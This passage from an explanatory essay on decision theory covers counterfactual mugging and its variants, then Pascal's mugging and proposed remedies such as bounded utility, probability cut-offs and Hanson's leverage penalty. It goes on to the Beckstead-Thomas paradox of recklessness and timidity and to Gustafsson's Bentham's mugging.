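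*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this look less strange with a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob, who knows how she plays. Bob then states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does this, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, so she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, or $0.50 on average. If she never shows her card, Bob's credence stays at 0.5 and she loses only $0.25 each time.

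When Alice hides a low card, she loses $0.25 that she could have saved by showing it. Like any decent poker player, she accepts this loss for the sake of the hands in which her card is high. A critic can reply that poker players play many hands, so a loss on one earns them money on others, whereas Omega plays once. The comparison is therefore most persuasive when the game repeats, but followers of CDT would often pay in that case too.

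UDT also needs a set of starting credences. *Embedded Agency* says that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations, but Nesov's victim had never heard of the game. A defender could reply that you should use the credences you would have had if you had considered the game beforehand. But if your starting credences already take into account that the coin landed tails, then under UDT you should refuse. This is Carlsmith's worry about how much you should forget.

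### Perhaps you are the prediction

Cooper and colleagues study whether followers of CDT can get the benefits of a good policy without adopting UDT if they suppose, as in Neal's argument, that they might be the predictor's simulation. In Newcomb's problem, if you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

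The same calculation works for Omega if it simulates your response to tails only when the coin really lands heads. One person then hears the request on heads, the simulated one, and one hears it on tails, the real one. If you are equally likely to be either, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is the original $4,950. (This assumes that the simulated person cares how much money the real one gets.)

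However, a simulated person who hears that the coin landed tails has been told something false, which raises the earlier problem about Omega's honesty. Your reason for paying would also be that the coin might have landed heads. Under CDT, someone who is sure that it landed tails and that she is real still has no reason to pay.

Cooper and colleagues show that their approach can be extended to predictors that don't literally run simulations, provided the predictor's response varies continuously with your probability of choosing each act. If the response jumps, then in some cases no reasonable view about who you might be makes CDT always compatible with the best policy.

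### No-mega

A commenter on Nesov's post invented a rival being called No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega but doesn't ask you for anything. No-mega predicts whether you would have paid if you had never met it and Omega had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (One commenter got 9/29, or about 0.31, by counting the $100 as $1,000.) If the two beings are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475.

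Schwarz makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the demon gives the million to people disposed to take both boxes. He thinks this case looks completely analogous to the original, so a reward for a disposition is poor evidence that it is rational.

Someone who pays because of UDT can't easily dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega has appeared and No-mega hasn't. If that were a good reason to ignore No-mega, it is hard to see why the coin landing tails wouldn't be a good reason to ignore the $10,000. One participant in the discussion made this argument. Another at first thought that No-mega could be ignored, but came to agree that your response to Omega can affect what you get even in worlds where Omega never appears, and that the answer depends on p.

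The best defence of paying therefore depends on how likely No-mega was to begin with. A being that rewards people for refusing Omega has to know about Omega's game and take an interest in it, which seems less likely than Omega's game alone. For every No-mega, you can also imagine an opposite being that rewards people for paying Omega. If the two are equally likely and offer the same reward, they cancel out, leaving the original $4,950. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on a judgement about the probabilities of imaginary beings, as does Pascal's mugging.

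### A version where refusing costs you either way

Some people refuse to pay Omega on the principle that you should consider only outcomes consistent with what you know. Chris Leong and another forum contributor independently devised the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma as a counterexample to this principle. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 however the coin lands, and someone who always refuses gets nothing.

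Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version with higher stakes. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done on the other result and seals the prediction in an envelope. It explains all this and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope and does $1 million worth of damage to you if it predicted that you would have refused. One commenter said he would refuse, because the punishment depended on another version of him who didn't exist. Others answered that he had just told everyone what he would have done on the other result, so Omega would punish him.

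Another commenter objected that Omega offers a bribe in the original version but makes a threat in the refined one, and that giving in to threats encourages more of them. Leong replied that we should assume nobody will ever find out and Omega will never do this again.

A more serious difficulty is that the dilemma may not bear on counterfactual mugging. A critic discussing *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* noted that followers of EDT can also get the $9,900 if they believe that they would do the same on heads as on tails. Paying is then good news about what they will receive in the real world, as taking one box is in Newcomb's problem, so they don't need to care about outcomes they know didn't happen.

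One suggested repair is to make the two requests different, so that your choice on heads no longer settles your choice on tails. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails:

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,800 | $9,850 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$200 | $4,900 |
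| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying on both heads and tails has the highest average payoff, but it is no longer the best policy for both outcomes. If the coin lands tails, people who pay only on heads do $200 better than people who always pay. To persuade someone to pay the $200 on tails, you have to appeal to what they would have got on heads, and a person who refuses to pay Nesov's Omega won't accept that appeal. The dilemma shows that it can be a mistake to ignore what you would have done in other circumstances, but not that you should make sacrifices for circumstances you know never arose.

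### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says the digit is 8 and asks you for $100 because it is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different, but Nesov wanted to show that this doesn't matter. If you can't work out the digit, you may give it a 50% chance of being odd, and the bet looks as good as it did with the coin.

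Omega's prediction is harder to specify. Suppose the digit is odd, you will calculate it before answering, and you plan to pay only if it is odd. If Omega simply forecasts your behaviour, it would predict that you will pay, because you will find that the digit is odd. You would then get the $10,000 without ever having to pay on an even digit.

So Nesov has Omega alter you instead. If you were a computer program with a subroutine that checks whether the digit is odd, Omega would replace the subroutine's answer with "even" and see whether the rest of the program paid. A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what you would do if the digit were even, just as there is none to what you would do if 1 were even. The result depends on how Omega makes the change. But there is an objective answer to what you would do if you were told the digit was even, since Omega only has to give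 you that input. Leong proposed the same solution for the driver in the desert.

The commenter also suggested a reason to pay. If you calculate that the digit is even, you can't tell whether it really is or Omega has altered your calculation, so you should act as though you didn't know.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an AI that has to write a successor program to face Omega. The AI can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but its successor can. Making the successor pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI accepts, so its successor has to pay even when the digit is even and that fact is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post raises the question of whether anyone should keep caring about worlds where arithmetic is different.

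One commenter thought that the successor should not pay, because UDT assumes a fixed set of possible worlds, and a calculation can show that some of them were never possible. The AI could reply that it made a good bet given the information it had. But nobody would accept the same bet about a digit they already knew, and an agent with a faster computer would know more digits. As with the coin, whether to pay depends on which facts you treat as unknown. Nesov changed his mind more than once about whether a human should pay, though he trusted the theory on which a human should.

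### Extremely counterfactual mugging

Another variant has no coin. Omega predicts whether you would pay $100 if it asked. If it predicts that you would, it gives you $1,000 and doesn't ask. It asks only people it predicts will refuse, and it has asked you.

Let s be the probability that Omega predicts a person correctly, r the reward and d the demand. Someone with a policy of paying gets r with probability s. With probability 1 − s, Omega mistakes her for a refuser and asks for the money, and she loses d. Her expected result is:

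s × r − (1 − s) × d

If Omega is right 80% of the time, payers average 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $100 = $780. The forum participant who gave the formula said that refusers get nothing, but this is true only if Omega never mistakes a refuser for a payer. If it makes that mistake 20% of the time, refusers average 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, so paying is still a much better policy.

Being asked to pay is also evidence that you will refuse. Out of 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, this Omega asks 200 payers and 800 refusers, so 80% of the people it asks will refuse. Hearing an Omega merely announce that you will pay is instead evidence that you will. Anyone who thinks you should do whatever you are certain to do would therefore have to pay the Omega that makes the announcement and refuse a perfectly accurate version of this one, even though only the second ever rewards people for being willing to pay.

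If Omega is perfect, it never asks anyone who would pay, so several participants concluded that there was nothing to decide. One said that of course he wouldn't pay, because Omega had already predicted that he wouldn't. This reasoning has the same flaw as the argument that you must pay $5 because Omega says you will. Omega asks him because he would refuse, and if he were someone who would pay, he would have $1,000 instead.

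Another participant reasoned that if he decided to pay a perfect Omega, he should expect to fail. His banknotes might be counterfeit, the wind might blow them away, or he might have a heart attack before he could hand them over. The pay-now argument involves similar accidents, but here they would stop him from paying. He thought he might as well choose to pay, since he didn't expect to lose the money. He withdrew most of this argument when he realised that the others were not assuming such a reliable Omega.

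## Pascal's mugging

Omega is honest, but the stranger in Pascal's mugging is almost certainly lying. The argument for paying him is that even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth outweighs the loss of five dollars if he promises or threatens something big enough.

The name refers to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that you should live as a religious believer, since even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. A common reply is that another possible god might reward unbelievers infinitely, so the infinities cancel. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) asked whether very large finite numbers could cause the same problem, since nothing guarantees they will cancel.

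His stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) 7,625,597,484,987 threes high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

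Yudkowsky combined this threat with Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives a hypothesis a prior probability of roughly 1/2<sup>K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. If the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, its probability is about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>, but dividing 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10<sup>301</sup> still leaves an enormous number. A short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stranger can greatly raise the stakes while making his story only a few bits longer.

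The problem can arise even if nobody makes a threat. As *Pascal's Muggle* explains, expected utility adds up the contributions of every hypothesis, and the sum may not converge. If the nth hypothesis has a probability of 1/2<sup>n</sup> and puts 3<sup>n</sup> lives at stake, the contributions are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, so the sum grows without limit.

Yudkowsky didn't think you should pay, and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality. He worried about an artificial intelligence that did the sums literally and had no such reluctance.

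### A wallet with ten livres in it

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, realises he has forgotten his gun, and offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring back double its value the next day. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the value.

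The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he will keep his promise. Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 livres is worth 20 livres on average, twice what Pascal would give up.

Pascal still refuses, with good reason. He put the chance that the man would keep a promise of 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, and he thinks the man is much less likely to turn up with 20,000.

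The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. He has also heard how Pascal makes decisions. Pascal maximizes expected utility, counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and doesn't discount for risk or delay. His utility is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he will also use them to keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore break even, and the mugger's final offer is 1,000 quadrillion:

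(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can't find a mistake in the mathematics, and he hands over his wallet.

A lower credence wouldn't have protected Pascal. If the wallet is worth c and your credence is p, paying has a positive expected value whenever the promised reward is above c/p, so the mugger can calculate a sufficient offer for any fixed credence above zero. If Pascal had said one in a googol (10<sup>100</sup>), the mugger would have needed to promise only a little more than a googol days.

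Pascal's mistake may have been to answer the mugger's question with a single credence for any promise the mugger might make, although he had just pointed out that his credence depended on the size of the promise. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports that the philosopher Peter Baumann objected to this step in 2009. It adds that the mugger's next statement could be about anything, including mathematical claims that nobody can settle.

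Yudkowsky thought Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the real problem. He was willing to give a random person less than one chance in 10<sup>18</sup> of having such powers, which is low enough to justify refusing an offer of 1,000 quadrillion days. The complexity penalty fails only against much larger numbers, such as a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol).

### Putting a limit on utility

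Pascal could deny that each extra happy day adds as much value as the earlier ones. Suppose he thinks no number of extra days could be worth more than a million times as much as one day. At his credence of one in 10 quadrillion, the best possible promise is then worth 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup>, or a ten-billionth of a day, so he keeps his wallet.

Limiting how much an agent can value any outcome blocks the mugging only if the limit is low enough, given the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver. In an example from *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an agent never values anything above 20 billion and the mugger asks for 20. The agent should still pay if it thinks its chance of getting the maximum is greater than one in a billion.

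Replacing every utility f with f/(f + 1), which never reaches 1, keeps outcomes in the same order but changes how you rank gambles. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested this replacement and argued that limiting utility has no downside. On the original scale, a 10% chance of 100 is worth 10, so it beats a certain 1. On the new scale, the gamble is worth about 0.099 and the certain outcome 0.5, so the certain outcome wins. This change stops the mugging, but it also stops you from taking some risks that seem well worth taking.

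*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* adds that an immortal agent who reached the limit would have no reason to do anything more. A limit approached gradually avoids this, although later improvements would hardly matter. A limit on how bad things can be is harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that additional years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate. Since Yudkowsky's stranger threatens deaths, limiting only the value of good outcomes would not help against him.

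### Ignoring very small probabilities

Pascal can also refuse by treating every probability below some cut-off as zero. If his cut-off is one in a trillion, the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion counts as zero, and Pascal is left comparing one happy day with nothing. A forum summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* mentions that discounting small probabilities in this way protects against Pascal's mugging.

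*Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* shows how to take advantage of someone who ignores probabilities below a cut-off. Suppose your friend ignores probabilities of 1 in 20 or less. You offer to roll a 20-sided die, paying him a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and taking everything he owns on a 20. He ignores the 20, so he thinks he can't lose. If he plays 20 times, the chance that he loses everything is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

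With a lower cut-off, the same problem arises for a die with more sides. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how you describe it. If driving to work without a seat belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing you, you might ignore that risk every morning, but 10,000 such drives carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. You could apply the cut-off to the whole plan instead, but then you need a rule for where one plan ends and the next begins.

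Forum writers were still returning to limits and cut-offs in October 2025, in posts titled *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3: Bounded Utility Functions* and *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*

### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the probability rather than the utility. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he suggested that situations in which many people get hurt have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. If X people's lives depend on one person's choice, nearly everyone in that world is one of the X, so before looking at any other evidence, you should give yourself only about a one in X chance of being the person who chooses. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty.

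The size of the threat then cancels out. Whether X is a thousand or 3↑↑↑3, the expected number of lives you save by paying is about X × 1/X, or 1. Five dollars for a life would still seem like a bargain, and *Pascal's Muggle* describes someone haggling the mugger down to a penny for a proportionate share of the lives. So Yudkowsky adds the penalty for complexity. If the story takes 20 bits to describe, you should expect to save about one millionth of a life.

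Commenters soon found a way around Hanson's original penalty. The mugger could threaten to create a vast farm of suffering pigs. You have no reason to think you might have been one of the pigs, so counting people doesn't make you doubt that you are the one who decides their fate. Yudkowsky's later version counts every point in a chain of causes and effects, whether or not it is a person, so threatening pigs no longer avoids the penalty.

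The main problem is that no evidence you could receive would convince you of some claims. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. You still refuse, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more than a googol bits of evidence, and no human brain could receive that much. A few days later, a colleague shows you a simple theory of dark energy that fits all the data. You reject that too, because it implies that we could have a googolplex descendants, which would give people alive today too much influence.

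*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a similar objection about climate change. If climate change will affect billions or trillions of people, the penalty implies that you should start out almost certain that nobody alive now can do anything about it. This example is less damaging, because ordinary evidence can overcome a penalty of that size. Yudkowsky calculates that even if everyone who has ever lived on Earth were jointly responsible for 10<sup>80</sup> future centuries of life, the prior would be around 10<sup>−68</sup>, and about 226 bits of evidence would outweigh it.

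Yudkowsky also found that someone who still refuses to pay after seeing the sky tear open has failed to update on the evidence. The prior probability that the mugger is honest is 1/X, where X is the number of lives at stake. If the sight is a billion times likelier when he is honest, the probability rises to a billion/X, and paying saves a billion lives on average. So you pay, while remaining practically certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that his prior had been too low and would listen carefully to the mugger. But he thinks only real evidence should have this effect, so you should not pay a mugger who merely asks you to imagine the sky opening.

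### Credences that fall as the promise grows

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He won't state one credence for every promise, since naming odds first is like playing a game of who can say the higher number. Instead, he gives a formula. His credence that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is:

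1 / [10<sup>6</sup> × (x + 1,000)]

| Days promised | Pascal's credence | Expected days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 billion | 0.0000005 |
| 1 million | About 1 in a trillion | 0.000000999 |
| 1,000 quadrillion | About 1 in 10<sup>24</sup> | Just under 0.000001 |

However much the mugger promises, Pascal expects less than a millionth of a day in return.

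The mugger then asks what the deal is worth before he has named a figure. Pascal guesses that the chance that the mugger will promise n days is 1/2<sup>n</sup>, which makes the total tiny. The mugger's boss arrives and claims that for a promise of n days, 2<sup>n</sup> other visitors are silently promising the same. The 2<sup>n</sup> cancels the 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so each large value of n now contributes nearly a millionth of a day. Since there are infinitely many values, the total is infinite. Pascal gives the boss's story one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite total divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite.

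Pascal escapes by replacing x with 2<sup>x</sup> in his formula. The mugger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet.

There is some independent reason for the credence to fall, since keeping a larger promise takes more power, while lying about one is no harder. But this doesn't settle how fast the credence should fall, and the mugging works whenever it falls too slowly. The forum post *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, on the grounds that keeping your wallet is obviously rational. It concedes that some long-shot gambles would still be worth taking.

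*Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* argues that the credence shouldn't fall faster than the reward rises either. Suppose your credence in a promise of R dollars is 0.02/R<sup>2</sup>. A promise of $1 is worth 2 cents, so you would pay a penny for it. A promise of $2,000 is worth a thousandth of a cent, so you wouldn't pay $20 for it. Yet if the mugger makes the penny offer 2,000 times, you pay $20 for promises that add up to $2,000. These choices look inconsistent, but they may not be, because someone who couldn't produce $2,000 might still produce a dollar now and then. If he tells you at the start that he will make all 2,000 offers and keep either all of the promises or none, you can treat them as one large promise and refuse from the beginning.

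### Rewards that nobody mentioned

Hiller and Hasan's own solution resembles the reply about other gods. The mugger points to one remote possibility, in which you pay and receive a vast reward. There may be many unmentioned possibilities in which you receive an equally vast reward for keeping your wallet. If paying and refusing each have a chance p of bringing a reward R, paying is worth pR − c and refusing is worth pR, so refusing is better by c, the value of the wallet.

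This doesn't require any change to expected utility theory, but the chances have to match very closely. Suppose that, in Bostrom's case, a reward is 2% less likely if Pascal refuses than if he pays. The difference in probability is 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, which multiplied by 1,000 quadrillion happy days gives an expected gain of two happy days, so Pascal should pay. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a difference far beyond the millionth decimal place would be enough to favor paying.

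Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought that the chances of harm and benefit do match. One said that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably doom a vast number of people, but it might just as well save them, so nobody worries about it. Yudkowsky answered that nothing forces the probabilities to be exactly equal, and that the mugger's words must be some evidence. Perhaps they are evidence against paying, because someone with such powers would hardly need five dollars. But then the probabilities would still be unequal, and refusing would be so important that you ought to give up your house rather than pay him.

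The reply is more convincing when the mugger has no special powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal's present-day descendant to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. Doubting his honesty doesn't help, since small acts may well have distant effects. But it is hard to see why those effects would be more likely to be good if the descendant buys the pint than if he doesn't.

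### Fifty thousand deals with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas show the drawback of refusing all gambles on tiny probabilities. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more happy year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with a probability of 0.999. Next, he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.998. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night. To avoid ending up with such a ticket, you must refuse at least one swap, even though it offers ten times as many years for a 0.1% lower probability.

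Every swap looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the one you started with. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of the value of such prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: however good a certain payoff is and however tiny a probability is, some finite payoff with that probability is better.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for even a very slight fall in its probability.
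- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, you can always find a payoff big enough to make the next small fall in probability worthwhile. Repeating this takes you from certainty to as small a probability as you like in a finite number of steps. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, and the theory is reckless.

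In a summary of the paper, Francis illustrates the two extremes with everyday examples of someone who runs out of toilet paper because he won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark because his lottery ticket might win.

Limits on utility and cut-offs for probability both lead to timidity. Hanson's penalty and falling credences don't help with the devil, because they are about what to believe and the devil's story already gives you the probabilities. Even if no one should ever believe such a story, you would still not know which ticket is better.

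Timid theories can also make your choices depend on people you cannot affect. Suppose the total value of N happy lives is N/(N + 1,000), which never reaches 1. You can create 1,000 lives for certain or take a 10% chance of creating a million:

| Happy lives that already exist elsewhere | Value added by 1,000 for certain | Value added by 10% chance of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0999 |
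| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |

The certain option is about five times better if nobody else has ever lived, but the gamble is about fifty times better if a million people lived happily in some remote age. It is strange that you would need to know about the distant past before choosing.

Hayden Wilkinson's Indology argument uses uncertainty about the past. Suppose you prefer a modest good for certain to a tiny chance of a vast one. You don't know how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, and extreme amounts are not too unlikely. Adding this uncertainty to both options can give the gamble a better chance of reaching any given total, which seems to make it the better choice. But if you studied the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much good there was, you would go back to the safe option, whatever the amount. You would therefore be choosing the gamble while knowing that learning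 the answer would change your mind.

In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) objects that the general principles behind both arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism (roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness). Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that if you are certain to prefer something once you know more, you should prefer it now. A reckless agent violates this principle.

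If you are reckless, then for every n there is a payoff so large that a 1-in-2<sup>n</sup> chance of it is better than n happy years for certain. Put all of these payoffs into one lottery, with a 1/2 chance of the first, a 1/4 chance of the second, and so on. An unscratched ticket is then better than any finite number of happy years, although every ticket pays a finite number. Suppose you have one ticket and there is another just like it on the table. Once you scratch yours, you will be willing to give up a year to exchange it for the other one, whatever it pays. You know this before you scratch, but the two tickets are equally good until then, so it would be foolish to give up a year to exchange them.

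A reckless person therefore can't use Wilkinson's principle to criticise someone who refuses long shots. Beckstead and Thomas also accept that recklessness conflicts with plausible principles like it, and present the problem as a paradox rather than a defence of taking the devil's deals. Handing over your wallet is one way to be consistent about risk, but it isn't right just because the alternatives are odd.

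### The same mugger every night

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes Pascal as a money pump, because the mugger can repeat the offer until Pascal has nothing left. Strictly speaking, a money pump is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one and that is certain to leave him worse off by his own standards, but Pascal's loss is only nearly certain.

Suppose he pays a different mugger one happy day's worth of money every night for 30 years, or about 11,000 payments. If each promise independently has one chance in 10 quadrillion of coming true, the chance that any of them does is about one in a trillion, so he will almost certainly die poor. But his expected gain is 11,000 × 99, or more than a million happy days, so by his own standards he has done well. We can call him irrational for losing only if we assume the point in dispute, that expected utility is a bad guide when probabilities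 are tiny.

Pascal can't defend himself by saying that things will average out, though. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that this defence works only if you can play about as many times as the odds against you. Pascal would need 10 quadrillion nights, or about 27 trillion years.

The same mugger should find it harder to succeed twice. He promised to deliver tomorrow, so if tomorrow passes without any bliss, Pascal will know the promise was false, and the mugger will need a later deadline or a better story. A policy of paying would also attract more muggers, as with blackmail, but that is a reason to refuse only if the cost of the extra muggings outweighs a vast expected gain.

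The lottery tickets come closer to proving irrationality. A reckless person scratches his ticket and, whatever number he finds, gives up a year for the unscratched one. He then has an unscratched ticket again but has lost a year, and someone with a supply of tickets can repeat the trade. The argument requires a lottery with no largest prize, however, so he can reply that nobody could ever run one. Bostrom's mugger, who claims only finite powers but sets no limit on them, was careful not to rule out such a lottery.

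### Bentham's mugging

Johan Gustafsson's dialogue *Bentham's Mugging* removes the tiny probabilities. Its victim is Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who wants to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, no matter whose. The mugger threatens to injure himself unless Bentham pays.

Suppose the injury would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the money, and Bentham is 90% sure that the mugger means it. Refusing is then 900 times as bad in expectation as paying. A limit on utility makes no difference at these stakes, no sensible cut-off excludes a probability of 90%, and Hanson's penalty wasn't meant for claims about one person hurting himself. If Bentham pays, the mugger can come back tomorrow and threaten himself again.

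Most people would walk away, partly because they think the mugger is responsible for what he does to himself. Bentham can't appeal to that responsibility directly, since he counts the injury as equally bad whoever causes it. He can refuse if paying would encourage enough further threats, so his decision again depends on how his policy affects the number of demands.

The case suggests that being easy to exploit is weak evidence of irrationality. A kidnapper could repeatedly take money from parents because they love their children, but nobody would infer that they ought to care less. If Pascal's payments show that something is wrong with his view of risk, it must be because the chance he is paying for is worth so little, not just because he keeps losing money.

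### When the pay-now argument becomes a mugging

In Bostrom's case, Pascal doubts nearly everything the mugger tells him, but a vast reward is at stake. Omega's bare announcement is almost the reverse, because you may be almost certain that Omega is right, and only your $5 is at stake.

The pay-now argument supplies something to lose, since refusing may lead to a harmful payment later. Its threshold for q, the probability of that payment, was c/(c + d), where c is the $5 and d is the extra harm. Against a fallible Omega, q may be very small. But as the feared harm grows, the threshold falls towards zero:

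| Extra harm feared | Pay $5 now if q is above | Unharmed refusers needed to rule that out |
|---|---|---|
| $4,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $1 million | About 5 in a million | 600,000 |
| $1 billion | About 5 in a billion | 600 million |
| $1 trillion | About 5 in a trillion | 600 billion |

The last column uses the standard rule of thumb that if n people have refused Omega without harm, you can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3/n. To show that the risk of a billion-dollar accident is below the relevant level, you would need a record of 600 million harmless refusals. For a trillion-dollar accident, you would need more people than have ever lived. So if you fear something bad enough, no record of Omega's announcements can show that refusing is safe, and the argument for paying has become a Pascal's mugging.

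The same replies are available, with the same drawbacks. You could limit how bad an outcome can be, ignore a risk of five in a billion, or expect larger accidents to be rarer. Another reply, that equally likely, unmentioned possibilities cancel out, works better here than it did for Pascal. Paying now helps only if it makes the harm less likely. Pascal's mugger claimed that the reward depended on getting the wallet, but Omega hasn't mentioned any harm or said that paying early would avoid it. Unless you have other evidence that refusing is dangerous, a billion-dollar disaster is as likely if you hand over the $5 as if you keep it.
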